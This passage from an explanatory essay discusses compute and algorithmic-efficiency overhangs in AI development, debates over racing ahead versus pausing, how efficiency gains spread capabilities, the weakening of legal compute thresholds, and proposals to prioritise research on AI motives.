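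In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander gives a reason to take even a gradual version seriously. He points out that five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, mostly because developers had to scale up. Now that they have, any leading lab could quickly give a new method enough compute to train a model the size of a human brain.

He estimates the waiting time with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that things tend to last about as long again as they have already lasted. If T years have passed since the last big discovery, the chance of another within t years is:

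t / (t + T)

The transformer is nine years old, so there is a 25 percent chance of something equally important within three years and a 50 percent chance within nine. This forecast is very crude, but it shows why powerful AI isn't necessarily far off even if it needs a new method.

Alexander expects labs to switch methods only when language models stop improving, and progress to then continue from the same point at the same rate. This seems to conflict with his point about scaling, because if the chips are already there, a much more efficient method could start well beyond the point where language models stopped.

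### Would building AI sooner avoid an overhang?

In February 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave the overhang as a reason to prefer building AI soon. He wrote in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* that an early start would probably slow the later transition to much more powerful systems, "due to less of a compute overhang". A slower transition would give people more time to solve safety problems by trial and error.

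If the first very capable system needs most of the world's AI chips, nobody can run thousands of copies of it or immediately train something a hundred times larger. Progress has to wait for factories to make more chips. If the same system arrives later, more chips will be available. If the computing power of the chips sold each quarter kept growing 2.5× a year, it would be about 16 times as large three years later.

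The same reasoning applies to a pause. A ban on large training runs would increase the overhang if companies went on buying chips, but a ban that also stopped the growth of hardware wouldn't.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the hardware overhang argument for racing ahead "pretty bad" in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, a page on their book's website. They argue that intelligence may have thresholds where a small improvement has enormous effects, as it did between chimpanzees and humans. An AI that needs a large share of the world's chips might be clever enough to invent better algorithms and chip designs, and thousands of much faster systems could soon follow. They think there is plenty of room to improve efficiency, because a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city while a person uses about as much as a large light bulb.

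They add that the overhang could appear anyway. If training takes more hardware than running the finished system, many chips become available to run copies when training ends. And even if every step were gradual, they don't see how releasing smarter systems as fast as possible would help people learn to build safe ones. Soares has long argued that some alignment work has to happen in sequence, so it takes years no matter how many people work on it.

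*Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* points out that Altman later planned to build far more chips, which would increase the overhang he had warned about. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that he had only wanted an excuse to race ahead. His conduct doesn't make his argument wrong, but the argument has a related flaw. Rapid progress in AI attracts money for hardware, as Anthropic's rising spending on compute shows, so building AI sooner has also meant building chips sooner.

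It also can't prevent an overhang that comes from an unexpected insight. A lab that uses every chip it owns can still find a method the next day that is a hundred times as efficient. Finding that method earlier would at most mean there were fewer chips to run it on.

### Who gains when methods become more efficient?

Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) describes two effects of such improvements. The access effect lets more developers reach a given level of performance. The performance effect lets every developer reach a higher level with the same money.

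A simple example shows how the two effects work together. Three developers have fixed amounts of compute, and efficiency improves tenfold a year for all of them. They all want a capability that would take 10^27 FLOP with today's methods:

| Developer | Training compute | Reaches the capability | Effective compute after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 10^26 FLOP | After 1 year | 10^31 FLOP |
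| Medium | 10^24 FLOP | After 3 years | 10^29 FLOP |
| Small | 10^22 FLOP | After 5 years | 10^27 FLOP |

The small developer eventually reaches a given capability, but the large one still has 10,000 times as much effective compute. Better methods therefore let more developers reach existing capabilities, while the leader keeps its advantage in developing new ones.

How much a lead matters depends on the task. If performance has a ceiling, as in recognising handwritten digits, competitors eventually catch up and the leader's extra compute is worth little. In financial trading, by contrast, a tiny advantage can bring in most of the profit.

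In the model, developers have fixed budgets, share the same methods and use only AI systems they trained themselves. In reality, leaders increase their budgets faster and keep some methods secret, which widens their lead over other developers. Releasing a system's parameters narrows that lead immediately, because others can use the system without training it themselves.

The delay between the first developer and the others gives people time to prepare for dangerous capabilities. In the example, they have two years before the medium developer catches up and four before the small one does. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leaders could use this time to test their models for dangers, warn governments and use their stronger systems for defence. This won't work against every threat. For example, a very good protein model may not find a cure for a poison that a weaker model helped to design. Some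 dangerous tools also never needed much compute. AlphaFold, the protein predictor, took about a thousandth as much compute to train as GPT-3.

A sudden insight would remove most of this delay. If someone published a method a hundred times as efficient, the medium developer could immediately match the large developer's previous system. Byrnes goes further, expecting that tens of thousands of people and organisations around the world could train a superintelligence once they knew the method.

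A careful lab can also achieve less when AI needs less hardware. Suppose the leading lab realises that its next system would be impossible to control and decides not to build it. If the method needs a great deal of hardware, only a few other companies have to make the same decision. As efficiency improves, more developers have to make it, and the danger comes from the least careful of them.

### Compute thresholds in law

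Several laws use training compute to identify the most powerful models. Compute is easy to calculate, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers models above 10^26 FLOP and imposes stricter duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

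Both laws are in force. California is still deciding how to apply its law, and Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect its choices to affect AI rules elsewhere in the United States and abroad. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

A fixed threshold becomes less useful as software improves. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP today. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, the same capability takes 10^25 FLOP after one year and 10^24 after two, which is well below the European threshold. The timing depends on the rate:

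| Efficiency gain per year | Compute needed after two years | Falls below 10^25 FLOP after | Eight chips could do it in 90 days after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.5 years | 9.1 years |
| 3× | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.1 years | 7.6 years |
| 10× | 10^24 FLOP | 1 year | 3.6 years |

The last column assumes chips that do 10^15 FLOP per second at 40 percent of their top speed. It is probably too pessimistic, because some of the best methods help much less in small training runs. But even at the slowest rate, the compute needed for the capability falls below the European threshold in two and a half years.

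Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5's capability score with about an eleventh of the training compute. If Epoch AI's estimates are right, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would include GPT-5 but not Kimi K2.5, and a threshold of 10^26 would include neither.

Lawmakers can lower a compute threshold, but then it applies to more developers. In November 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed American threshold of 10^25 FLOP. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he argued that it was about 100 times below the compute of leading models and would burden small companies to the advantage of rich ones. His concern about cost is reasonable, but a threshold that stays close to the leaders' compute will miss older capabilities as they come to need less compute, however dangerous they are.

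The European law lets the European Commission change its threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, which helps if the Commission acts quickly enough. A compute threshold is still more useful for regulating the first appearance of a capability than its spread. The largest investors usually develop a capability first, and governments can find their data centres. It is much harder to track everyone who could repeat the result two or three years later.

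Barnett warns that strict caps on how many FLOP a developer may use, or how many chips it may own, could encourage researchers to look for methods that need less compute. If they succeeded, more developers could build powerful systems without breaking the caps, so he thinks governments would have to combine caps with other measures.

### Choosing which insights come first

If an efficient method could be dangerous, it matters what people know about controlling it when someone discovers it. Byrnes has made this case to Dileep George, an AI researcher who studies how the cortex learns. Both men think the cortex's algorithm may be the key to human-level AI. Byrnes wants researchers to work out how to give such a system good motives before they work out exactly how it learns.

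He thinks the brain handles these two problems in different places. The cortex learns about the world, while the hypothalamus and brainstem supply innate drives, such as enjoying food, disliking pain and seeking friendship. In rodents, small groups of cells in the hypothalamus are central to both aggression and caring for young. Someone could therefore understand the cortex perfectly and still not know how to make a system care about people.

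Byrnes also uses the example of MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns games from rewards, to show that a system doesn't develop good motives just because it is good at learning. If MuZero's reward were always zero, it would act at random forever and never start helping anyone.

This is a concrete proposal for separating insight into performance from insight into control, which Soares doubts is possible. If Byrnes is right about the brain, research on innate drives would make a future system easier to direct without causing it to be built much sooner. But nobody has built such a system, so nobody can check whether the two parts separate as neatly in a machine.

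It would also be hard to get researchers to follow this order. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects the crucial work to come from people who experiment with small models and publish their results online. He thinks it's a waste of time even to discuss regulating them. Many of them describe their work with words like "controllability" and "interpretability". Byrnes believes they are sincere but mistaken, so a funder who wants safer methods can't rely on those descriptions.

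The researcher jefftk interviewed in 2017 thought it was pointless to try to steer the field more than a few years ahead, because neglected areas soon catch up once hardware improves. If that is right, research on the cortex would eventually succeed, whatever Byrnes persuaded people to do first.

But a few years might be enough, because Byrnes's argument only requires the work on motives to finish first. Kaufman also noted that steering helps less when powerful AI is far away, since neglected areas have more time to catch up. By that reasoning, steering should help more now than in 2017.

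A bigger difficulty is that faster hardware may help research on learning more than research on motives. It makes it easier to test whether a method learns well, because researchers can measure that with a score. It helps much less with predicting what a system would do if it had real power, since nobody can safely run that test. As hardware improves, discoveries about learning may therefore keep getting easier while discoveries about motives stay hard, giving researchers who want quick results more reason to study learning.
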